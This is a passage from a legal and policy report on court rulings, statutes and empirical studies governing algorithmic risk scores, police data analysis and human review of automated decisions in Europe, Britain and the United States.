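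For the longer term, the judges said legislators can either require an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, or allow earlier use and restrict the data and methods. If they choose earlier use, the statute itself must set the basic limits and explicitly exclude self-learning systems. The police can fill in technical details but must document and publish them. The judges considered this especially important because people rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so few will challenge the rules in court.

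The court in Karlsruhe judged the laws by everything they permitted, including things the police did not intend to do and could not yet do with the available technology. By contrast, the British Court of Appeal in Ed Bridges's case considered proportionality only for two deployments that had already happened. The German approach is probably better for systems that work out of public view, because software changes quickly and the police could acquire new functions without going back to parliament. Its drawback is that it can invalidate a law because of uses that may never occur.

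### New German laws and new complaints

Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new state and federal laws on police data analysis after the ruling, two of which had already been challenged in the Constitutional Court. Police in several states use data analysis software, and Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, discusses bills that would extend its use to the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office. She thinks the bills leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

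The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties group, helped bring the original case against Hesse. In a complaint dated 23 July 2025, the GFF (2025) challenges Bavaria's power to analyse data, arguing among other things that the statute must be clearer. In another complaint, against Hesse's police law, the GFF argues that the legislature has not limited the kind and amount of data enough to make the intrusion less serious. If the judges agree, Hesse will need a higher threshold of danger.

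Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, also find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the options the court gave them, particularly the choice of which databases to include. This may be because the police value these platforms largely for their breadth. Hesse's ministry told the court that the case management data were extremely important, and those data bring in most of the witnesses and accident victims. Leaving them out makes a platform less intrusive, but probably also less useful.

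Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further than the 2023 ruling by arguing that permanently merging police databases is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs a search. He considers the new laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits for keeping the merged data and no threshold for including someone's data. The ruling in S. and Marper that storage is itself an intrusion gives him some support. The counterargument is that the police already held all these records lawfully. But merging them makes it much easier to search for someone who was only ever a witness, and Botta's argument seems strongest for such people.

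Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, says that these tools will usually count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, but that the constitutional limits are still unsettled in many respects.

### Airline passengers

Under an EU directive, airlines send the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. Before passengers arrive or depart, software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Bookings can together reveal someone's travel habits, companions, finances, diet or health, even if each booking looks harmless on its own. The Belgian group Ligue des droits humains challenged the scheme, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

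In 2018 and 2019, staff who checked the software's matches found that at least five out of six people it had identified were wrong matches. The CJEU called this number "fairly substantial" but still considered the system suitable, because the system had found some passengers who posed a risk. The court added that suitability essentially depended on the human check working properly. Staff did not rule out the remaining one in six, but these people were not necessarily criminals, and the police still had to investigate them.

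The judges considered the intrusion undeniably serious, because the surveillance was continuous and covered everyone who took such a flight, whether or not there was any reason to suspect them. They nevertheless upheld the directive in June 2022 by interpreting it narrowly:

- **Purpose.** Authorities can use the data only against terrorism and serious crime that has an objective link, even an indirect one, to air travel.
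- **Databases.** The directive refers to "relevant databases", which could have let the units search almost anything, including intelligence files. The judges allowed comparison only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued an alert about.
- **Criteria.** They must target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect, and take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. They must not put people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, even indirectly.
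- **Flights within the EU.** A government cannot collect data on all of them unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press release.
- **Storage.** The directive set a period of five years. As eucrim's *Spotlight CJEU* explains, authorities now have to delete the data after six months unless they have found a connection with terrorism or serious crime.

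These changes were substantial enough for one commentary to have the title *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges took this to rule out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Their broader concern was that if nobody can understand why a program matched someone, staff cannot review the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it in court.

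The ruling leaves some doubt about how much machine learning it excludes. Engineers could train a model once, have people test and approve it, and then leave it unchanged until the next approved version. Such a model does not alter its own criteria, so they might count as pre-determined. But it could be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, and the judges' concern about review and legal remedies would then apply to it too. The ruling interprets a single directive, so it does not automatically bind police forces that use self-learning software for other purposes.

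The judges were unusually specific about the human check. A person at the unit must review every match, using clear and objective criteria, and look for signs of discrimination. The unit can pass a match to the police only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. It must keep records so that others can check its work. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

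The CJEU's approach to secrecy may also help governments with the problem that defeated SyRI. It lets them avoid revealing the criteria to fraudsters and smugglers in advance, while still allowing a judge to check whether the criteria are fair. Authorities do not necessarily have to show passengers the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must make sure that a passenger can understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

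### Durham's custody scores

Durham Constabulary in north-east England developed a model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with criminologists from Cambridge. Marion Oswald and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. Two of the four authors had a stake in the tool, since one worked for the force and another had built the model.

HART predicted whether, over the next two years, someone in police custody would commit a serious offence (a high score), only a less serious one (a moderate score), or none (a low score). The developers trained the model on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It used 34 pieces of information about each person. Twenty-nine concerned their criminal history, and the others were their age, their gender, two measures derived from their postcode, and the number of police intelligence reports about them.

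HART was a random forest, a model made up of 509 decision trees. Each tree used a series of questions about the person to reach one of the three scores, and the most common score became the prediction. The developers thought it worse to give a low score to someone who then committed a serious offence than to give a high score to someone who did not, so they deliberately accepted more errors of the second kind. When they tested HART on custody records from 2013, it gave the right score in about 63% of cases.

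The score was meant to help officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a four-month rehabilitation programme that let people with a moderate risk of reoffending avoid prosecution if they completed it. Someone HART wrongly scored as high risk could lose this chance to avoid a criminal record, and the model's cautious design made this error more common. The use of postcodes raised a concern similar to the one about SyRI. If the police pay more attention to areas with high scores, they will record more offences there, and a later version of the model may score the residents even higher. Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this risk.

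### Using a tool before anyone knows whether it works

Oswald and colleagues also proposed "experimental" proportionality, under which a court could accept an unproven tool for a limited time and under controlled conditions. This addresses a practical difficulty with the proportionality test. A force should not use a tool that restricts people's rights unless it brings some benefit, but the force may not be able to measure that benefit until officers use the tool. The force would gather evidence during the limited period, and it or the court could then reconsider whether the benefits justified the use. The tool's score would remain advisory, and the force would have to be able to explain it and let people challenge it.

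The obvious objection is that people would lose their liberty, or a chance to avoid prosecution, because of a tool that might not work. Patients in a drug trial usually consent and can leave, but a man in a police cell can do neither. Finding out two years later that the tool was inaccurate may help other people, but he may already have a conviction.

Supporters can fairly argue that the alternative to HART, custody officers' own judgement, is also unproven, since few forces have measured its accuracy. They can add that if a model predicts better than officers do, withholding it would be wrong. This supports comparing the two methods more than it supports acting on the model's scores straight away. A force can have the software score people without showing officers the results, so that nobody suffers from a wrong score during the trial, then check after two years whether the software or the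 officers predicted more accurately.

A hidden trial cannot show how officers behave when they see a score, so at some point a force would have to use the tool in real decisions. It could reduce the risk by starting with decisions in the person's favour. For example, officers could use a moderate score to offer Checkpoint to someone they would otherwise have prosecuted, but not use a high score to exclude anyone. Some of the people they spared might go on to hurt someone, but this approach would avoid the main objection and still produce useful evidence.

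The three European rulings offer only limited support for experimental proportionality. The Dutch judges did not require proof that SyRI worked, and the CJEU accepted a system whose matches were mostly wrong, so uncertainty about a tool's benefits does not necessarily make it unlawful. But the Dutch and German governments lost for other reasons, and a time limit would not have helped them much. A two-year trial of SyRI would have been just as opaque, and a temporary version of hessenDATA would still have included the witnesses and accident victims.

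Durham stopped using HART around 2020, reportedly because of the resources needed to keep updating the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements. By then it had scored more than 12,000 people, according to figures Fair Trials obtained from the force. There does not seem to be a published study of whether officers made better decisions with the scores than without them, which is what an experimental period was supposed to establish.

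### What led to strict scrutiny

No court ruled on HART, so its row in the table gives the concerns and conditions that Oswald and colleagues discussed.

| System | Main reasons for strict scrutiny | Main safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 17 broad categories of data; a secret model; risk reports with a significant effect on people who might never learn of them | Insight into the model, or other safeguards to make up for its secrecy; independent review of each project beforehand |
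| Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg | Almost no legal limits on data or methods; data about people whom nobody suspected; the possibility of detailed profiles | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, or strict limits on data and methods in the statute |
| Airline passenger data | Continuous surveillance of all passengers on the flights covered, without any suspicion; many wrong matches | Narrow purposes and databases; no self-learning criteria; human review of every match; access to the criteria for judges |
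| HART | Unproven benefits; effects on whether someone faced prosecution; possible bias from postcodes | A time limit and controlled use; advisory scores; explanations and a way to challenge them |

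## Deciding which decisions a person must take

Durham Constabulary treated its HART scores as advice, and the CJEU required a person to review every match in airline passenger data. Rules like these don't specify how much the person has to do. If a custody officer follows the score every time without looking at anything else, the score is advisory in name only. An agency therefore has to decide which of a system's outputs can take effect without approval, which need a person's decision, and what that person needs to exercise real judgment.

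### Two EU rules on automated decisions

In the EU, the rule depends on what the agency is doing. A police force investigating a burglary falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers authorities that prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or carry out criminal penalties. A welfare office checking a housing claim normally falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both laws restrict decisions "based solely on automated processing". The table compares Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 11 of the directive, whose text appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2020) on the British government's legislation website.

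| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Those with an adverse legal effect on a person, or that significantly affect them |
| When software may decide alone | If a law authorises it, a contract makes it necessary, or the person explicitly consents | Only if a law authorises it |
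| Minimum safeguards | For contracts and consent: the right to get a person to intervene, to give one's view and to contest the decision. Otherwise, suitable measures in the authorising law | The right to get a person to intervene |
| Sensitive data, such as health or biometric data | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, and with safeguards | Only with suitable safeguards |
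| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data | No separate rule | Banned |

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) gives examples of the decisions that Article 11 covers. The working party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection regulators, considered extra security measures or surveillance a typical adverse legal effect. Refusing to let a passenger board because of a blacklist would "significantly affect" her, but a trivial inconvenience would not. The directive makes no exception for consent, because someone dealing with the police is rarely free to refuse.

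An official can be involved before or after a decision takes effect. If an official really takes the decision and uses the software's output as one piece of evidence, the restriction on solely automated decisions does not apply. If a statute lets the software decide, the person affected can ask an official to review the case afterwards. For example, a legislature might let a camera system issue speeding fines automatically, provided that someone who had already sold the car can have an official cancel her fine.

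As a safeguard for automated decisions, the working party says that an official who intervenes must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and must review all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. It makes sense to expect at least as much of an official who approves a decision beforehand. Otherwise an agency could avoid the restriction on automated decisions with a weaker review than it would have to give people if it openly let the software decide.

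Article 22 is still in force, although the European Commission has proposed changing it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, writes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the article's structure appear to have been dropped from a draft compromise in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate.

### When a score is already the decision

Suppose a contractor calculates fraud scores and a welfare official decides whose payments to stop. The contractor can say that it only supplies information, and the welfare agency can say that a person decides. The CJEU dealt with a similar division of labour in a case usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

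In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and a broad outline of its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse refused to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

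The Wiesbaden judges worried about a gap in the law. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the lender could not explain it because SCHUFA had not shared it.

The CJEU held that producing a probability score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a case note published by Cambridge University Press. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability and rejected the argument that the score was only a preparatory step.

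The ruling is about contracts, so a court would have to extend it to cover a welfare agency's fraud scores. This seems a small step, because losing a benefit can matter more than being refused a loan, and the claimant faces the same gap in protection. Extending the ruling to police risk scores is a little less certain, because they fall under the directive. But the directive's wording is nearly the same, and it would be odd if people had less protection from a score that could lead to their detention than from one that could lead to a refused loan.

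If courts do extend the ruling, whether a risk score counts as a decision will depend on how officials use it. A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that some lenders treat a credit score as one factor among many, while others automatically refuse anyone below a threshold. Fraud scores could be used in either way. Officials in one town might suspend every payment with a score above 80, while those in another might read claimants' bank statements, phone them, and drop a third of the cases. The score would probably count as a decision in the first town but not in the second, even if both bought the same software.

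The phrase "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. An agency could record how often its officials depart from the score, but a low figure would be ambiguous. Officials who agree with 98% of the scores may be approving them without checking, or the scores may be very good. Records of what the officials looked at before they agreed would be better evidence.

A score that counts as a decision can still be lawful, but only if a law authorises automated decisions of that kind and contains suitable safeguards. An instruction in the staff manual to use professional judgement would not be enough.

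### What the AI Act expects of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act takes a different approach, because it regulates how companies design high-risk systems, a category that includes many police tools. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand it.** They need to know what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They also have to remain aware of automation bias.
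- **Disregard it.** They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to ignore, override or reverse its output.
- **Stop it.** They need a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

An officer using facial recognition would have to know, for instance, that a similarity score is not a probability. She would also need a way to reject a match, and to switch the system off if it started producing many false matches.

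Article 14 mainly binds the company that makes the system, and good design alone can't ensure effective oversight. If a sergeant asks officers for a written explanation whenever they reject an alert, but never when they accept one, they will soon learn not to reject alerts, even though the system lets them. Article 26 partly addresses this problem by requiring the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

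It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight is effective. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the reject button exists, but she would need to test how well officers catch errors to find out whether they press it when they should.

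### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and the two can work for different organisations. It may be enough for the system to log each check automatically.

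The benefit depends on the two people checking the match "separately". If each misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But an officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may not look very hard, and a close resemblance between two strangers could fool both reviewers.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A mistaken identification is most likely to lead to someone's detention in these fields, so a country that used this exception broadly would remove much of the rule's value. A police force that is short of staff cannot exempt itself, because the exception has to come from the law. Even where the exception applies, the Act still bans adverse decisions based solely on the system's output, so at least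 one person has to be properly involved.

The exception is easiest to defend in emergencies. Police looking for an abducted child in a busy station may lose her while they wait for a second opinion, although a colleague could probably compare two pictures on a phone within seconds. The exception is much harder to defend for retrospective searches, because a detective who has spent a week trying to identify a burglar from CCTV can wait an hour for someone else to check the match.

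### The delay to December 2027

Like the rules on retrospective searches, Article 14 does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed its start date for police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The regulation's stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

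Many police tools will have even longer to comply. If a company puts a system on the market before December 2027, the new duties will apply only once it significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The grace period covers the whole product model, including copies sold later. A police force could apparently buy a face search tool in 2029 and use it for months without meeting Article 14, as long as the company had first sold the same model before December 2027. This gives forces a reason to buy older designs.

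For now, agencies in the EU have to rely mainly on data protection law, together with the AI Act's existing limits on live facial recognition.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

British police used to work under a rule much like Article 11. *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, says they cannot take a significant decision by solely automated means unless a law requires or authorises it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely reversed this from February 2026. The police can now let software take such a decision without specific legal authority if they tell the person affected about it and let them make representations, request human intervention and contest the result.

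The older restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics, ethnicity or health. The police would still need explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision, before letting facial recognition software make a significant decision alone. The restriction would probably not cover a tool like HART, though someone could argue that the postcodes it used reveal ethnicity.

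Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so having an official automatically approve every output is not enough. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether a particular kind of review counts. This could give the police some certainty, but a government could also use the power to approve cursory reviews.

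A further exception lets the police leave out the safeguards where this is necessary, for example, to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and that person's involvement must be meaningful. If software marks a man for closer monitoring, he may never find out, so this later review could be his only protection.

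The British approach is defensible because software can handle simple decisions quickly and consistently, and requiring a law for each kind may delay useful changes. But it relies on people to complain. A man who gets a letter saying a computer has refused him something may not realise that he can ask for a person, or may be too afraid of the police to ask. The EU's approach at least makes legislators consider in advance whether the software should decide at all.

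The Act is in force, but the ICO is reviewing its police guidance because of it. Until the ICO settles what "meaningful" involves, police forces may interpret the word quite differently.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The closest American equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, including the FBI and the immigration authorities, but not the state and local police who do most of the country's policing. It also exempts national security systems.

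The memorandum sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a person oversees it, so a federal agency whose officials rely heavily on a risk score has to meet the requirements however carefully they review it. This avoids a weakness of the European and British rules, under which an agency can escape the restrictions on automated decisions by showing that an official was sufficiently involved.

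The agency has to test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt these practices and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, so agencies largely judge their own compliance. They have to publish inventories of their AI uses, which outsiders can check. An entry can show that an agency has a human review procedure, but not whether the reviewers have time to read the files.

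### Grading uses by consequence

None of these laws gives an agency a complete list of which outputs need a person and which do not. The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, a model for US state laws by a centre at New York University's law school, goes further. It covers police systems that can affect people's rights or safety, such as those that identify people, score risk, detect crimes or analyse evidence, and leaves out administrative tools such as scheduling software. A state authority would then choose a suitable form of oversight for each type of system:

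- **Officer review.** Before stopping a car because of a licence plate reader's alert, an officer confirms that the software read the plate correctly.
- **Expert review.** A forensic examiner checks whether she would independently reach the same result as a facial recognition system.
- **System monitoring.** Staff look for anomalies over time, such as a sudden jump in the number of gunshots that a city's sensors report.

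The timing of human review also varies. Someone should review a crime-detection alert before sending an officer, but can review an AI-written police report shortly after the incident. For privacy, the framework sorts uses by how intrusive they are. It would ban inherently intrusive uses with no legitimate police purpose, such as inferring someone's religion, and require a judge's warrant for inherently intrusive uses with a legitimate purpose, such as extracting the contents of a phone. It would allow other uses under limits on how much data officers can search and how long they can keep it.

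More controversially, the framework would allow some systems to operate without human oversight if oversight is neither practicable nor useful, for example because the system is more capable than people and their review would make it less reliable. Such a system would have to meet an exceptionally high performance standard. This is sensible for a narrow task like reading number plates. But accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. Even a system that never misidentified anyone could not settle whether it is fair to handcuff a wanted man in front of his children when he would have come to the police station voluntarily.

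People who work with or speak for affected communities may set different limits on AI than lawyers would. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics spent a day discussing 13 possible uses of AI in British policing, with a focus on racial bias. They worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled at lunchtime. Groups could rate each use as low risk (deploy with minimal checks), medium risk (deploy only in specific contexts with rigorous checks) or unacceptable risk (do not deploy), though not every group rated every use.

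| Use | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising feedback from the community | 3 groups | 2 groups | 0 |
| Classifying and summarising incident reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
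| Predicting whether an individual will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The paper reports that participants rejected three uses outright, but predicting reoffending was the only one that every group that rated it found unacceptable. Participants objected to the idea of making such predictions, not just to how forces might do it. They accepted live facial recognition on conditions, including that the police use it only against "high-harm crime" and check watchlists for bias. They generally preferred tools that give an officer more information to tools that might in effect take the decision. They also complained that people propose keeping a "human in the loop" without explaining how it would work.

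The workshop was small, and the organisers recruited mostly through a police programme on race, so the results don't show what the public or the police as a whole think. Every group also considered the uses in the same order, which may have influenced the later ratings. The reasons participants gave are probably more useful than the scores.

Together with the legal rules, the two sources suggest a rough scale:

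| What follows from the output | Example | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff organise files differently | Software groups burglary reports by method | Check samples regularly |
| An official looks more closely at someone | A flag puts a benefit claim on a list for checking | Read the file before taking any action against the person |
| Someone loses money or an opportunity | An agency suspends a payment | Decide on the whole file, normally after hearing from the person |
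| The police stop someone | An officer responds to a facial recognition alert | Check the match and decide whether a stop is justified |
| The police arrest or detain someone | A retrospective search produces a suspect's name | Find grounds in evidence other than the output, and get a second person to check the identification |

Even the lowest level can do harm. If software sorts crime reports by how solvable they look and detectives only ever reach the top half, the software has in effect closed the other cases. Nobody has used coercive power against the victims, but the workshop groups were more critical of a tool for deciding which investigations to continue than of facial recognition. An agency should therefore consider everyone an output could harm, including people who need the agency's help.

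The same product can also belong at different levels depending on how it is used. Participants were more comfortable with automatic transcription for recordings that would not become evidence than for evidence in court. An agency that approves a transcription tool for internal notes should decide again before prosecutors quote the transcripts.

### Two hundred flags in an hour

Suppose a fraud officer at a welfare agency opens a list of 200 benefit claims that software has flagged. Clicking "approve" suspends the payment, and clicking "reject" closes the case. She approves all 200 in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, although a typical file takes five minutes to read.

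Under the GDPR, the agency would struggle to show that she took these decisions. She has the authority to reject a flag, but she cannot have reviewed all the relevant data. The payments stopped because the software flagged them, so the reasoning in SCHUFA also suggests that the flags were the real decisions. The automatic suspensions are probably unlawful unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. If a police force used flags in the same way to put people under surveillance, Article 11 of the directive would probably lead to the same result.

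In Britain, her involvement would probably not be meaningful either, but the suspensions could still be lawful if the agency told the claimants and let them challenge the result. The agency would have to do more if the software had used sensitive data, such as health records. A US federal agency would have to treat the system as high-impact whether she spent 18 seconds or an hour on each file. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the software's maker could point out that its product has a reject button. The agency would find it harder to show that it had given her the support Article 26 requires.

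Eighteen seconds is sometimes enough. If the 200 flags were alerts from a licence plate reader, she could easily compare each photograph with the plate number the software had read. She would still not know whether the database was up to date, so an officer would have to consider that before stopping the car. If her approval only sent a claim to a colleague to read in full, the colleague would make the decision that mattered.

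Her approval rate is not conclusive either, because all 200 flags might be correct. An officer who rejected 20 at random would look more independent without being more careful. A supervisor could learn more by checking which records she opened and asking her to explain a few of the suspensions.

At five minutes a file, the list is just over two days' work for one person, so the agency could employ more officers or raise the score at which the software flags a claim. It could also have each flag trigger a letter asking for more information, so that nobody loses money before someone has read the file. If the agency believes the software is good enough to suspend payments alone, it should ask the legislature to authorise that openly instead of paying an officer to click "approve".

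## Measuring whether human review catches errors

An official can have the authority, training and time to reject a system's outputs and still approve wrong ones. Researchers have studied this by giving people a system's advice and recording what they do with it. The results vary widely between settings. In early trials, police officers in London accepted most of the facial recognition alerts they saw, many of them wrong, while American judges often ignored risk scores, including some correct ones.

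### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Green (2021) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer stops a man the system has wrongly identified as wanted, even though he has a tattoo that the wanted man doesn't. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a custody officer skips the questions about self-harm because the detainee's risk score is low. Rules on human review tend to miss errors of omission because they usually require someone to check the alerts a system issues, but not the cases it doesn't flag.

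The opposite mistake is to reject a correct output. A welfare officer who thinks the fraud software is useless may clear a claim that really is fraudulent. Psychologists call a general reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". Training that corrects one problem does not necessarily correct the other, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on military decision-making.

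A study of human review needs to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the wrongful override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that they reject. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because she also rejects every correct output. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin scores about 50% on both. A reviewer adds accuracy only if she rejects a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

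Averages can also hide selective adherence, which is following a system's advice when it fits one's prejudices and questioning it when it doesn't. Suppose an official suspends immigrants' benefits as soon as the software flags them but reads the whole file when it flags anyone else. Her overall detection rate might look acceptable, but most of the people she wrongly penalised would be immigrants.

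### What officers did with alerts in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could analyse 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom eight were on the watchlist and 14 were not.

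Green cites the trials as evidence that the police judged alerts to be correct at three times the true rate. Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts (62%), but only eight proved right (19%). This comparison is slightly harsh because it counts the four people who disappeared as wrong matches. If all four were on the watchlist, 12 alerts were right, and officers accepted about twice that number.

The officers did, however, reject 16 alerts. If all 16 were wrong, the officers caught about half of the wrong alerts. Nobody stopped those 16 people to check, so some of the alerts may have been correct. In that case, the officers were wrong to reject them and caught a smaller share of the wrong alerts.

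The technology has changed greatly since then, and less than 1% of the force's alerts in 2025 were false. An officer who accepted every alert today would nearly always be right, so the 2019 results are a poor guide to how many people the police now stop by mistake. They are still a reason to doubt that officers would spot the remaining errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails. There does not seem to be a newer independent study of how well London officers judge alerts.

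Noticing an error is not enough if the reviewer carries on anyway, as the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson did. A study that recorded only what they thought of the match would have counted their review as a partial success.

### Lay people with pretrial scores

Most US research on human review has been about risk scores in the criminal courts. Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited about 550 people online for *Disparate Interactions* (2019), showed them short profiles of defendants, and asked how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a computed risk score, which they could follow or ignore.

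*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, summarises the results. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Seeing the score also reduced how often participants wrongly rated both black and white defendants as dangerous, but its effect on ratings of high-risk defendants differed by race. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people changed their prediction after seeing the advice in only 7% of cases.

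These experiments test only how well people combine a score with a few facts to make a prediction. The participants had no legal training, could not question the defendant and had to weigh only risk. Judges have more information and more to consider, so they could plausibly do better or worse.

### Virginia's judges

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so anyone who scored below a cut-off got a recommendation for an alternative punishment, though judges did not have to follow it.

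Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cut-off score below which an alternative punishment was recommended. Two people whose scores differ by a point are probably very similar, so a large difference in their sentences likely comes from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment received one.

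The economists Stevenson and Doleac then looked at how sentencing changed when judges began receiving the score, using ineligible offenders as a comparison. Courts locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but more of those locked up had high scores. If the score had helped judges identify the dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but the economists found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

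Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient toward young people. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants tended to have high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less blameworthy. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points.

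It is hard to tell from reoffending alone how many of the judges' overrides were mistakes. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think that prison would be unjust. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record her decision as an error. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

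Other overrides are harder to defend. The 2019 version found no sign that the score had widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts where the score seemed to influence judges most. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. If reviewers are lenient mainly toward one race, adding human review to a tool can make its results less fair.

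### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a pretrial risk score in a randomized trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials received a report from the Public Safety Assessment at a randomly chosen half of first hearings and decided without one at the rest. The tool uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. The report also recommended either cash bail, which the person must pay to get out of jail, or a signature bond, which costs nothing up front.
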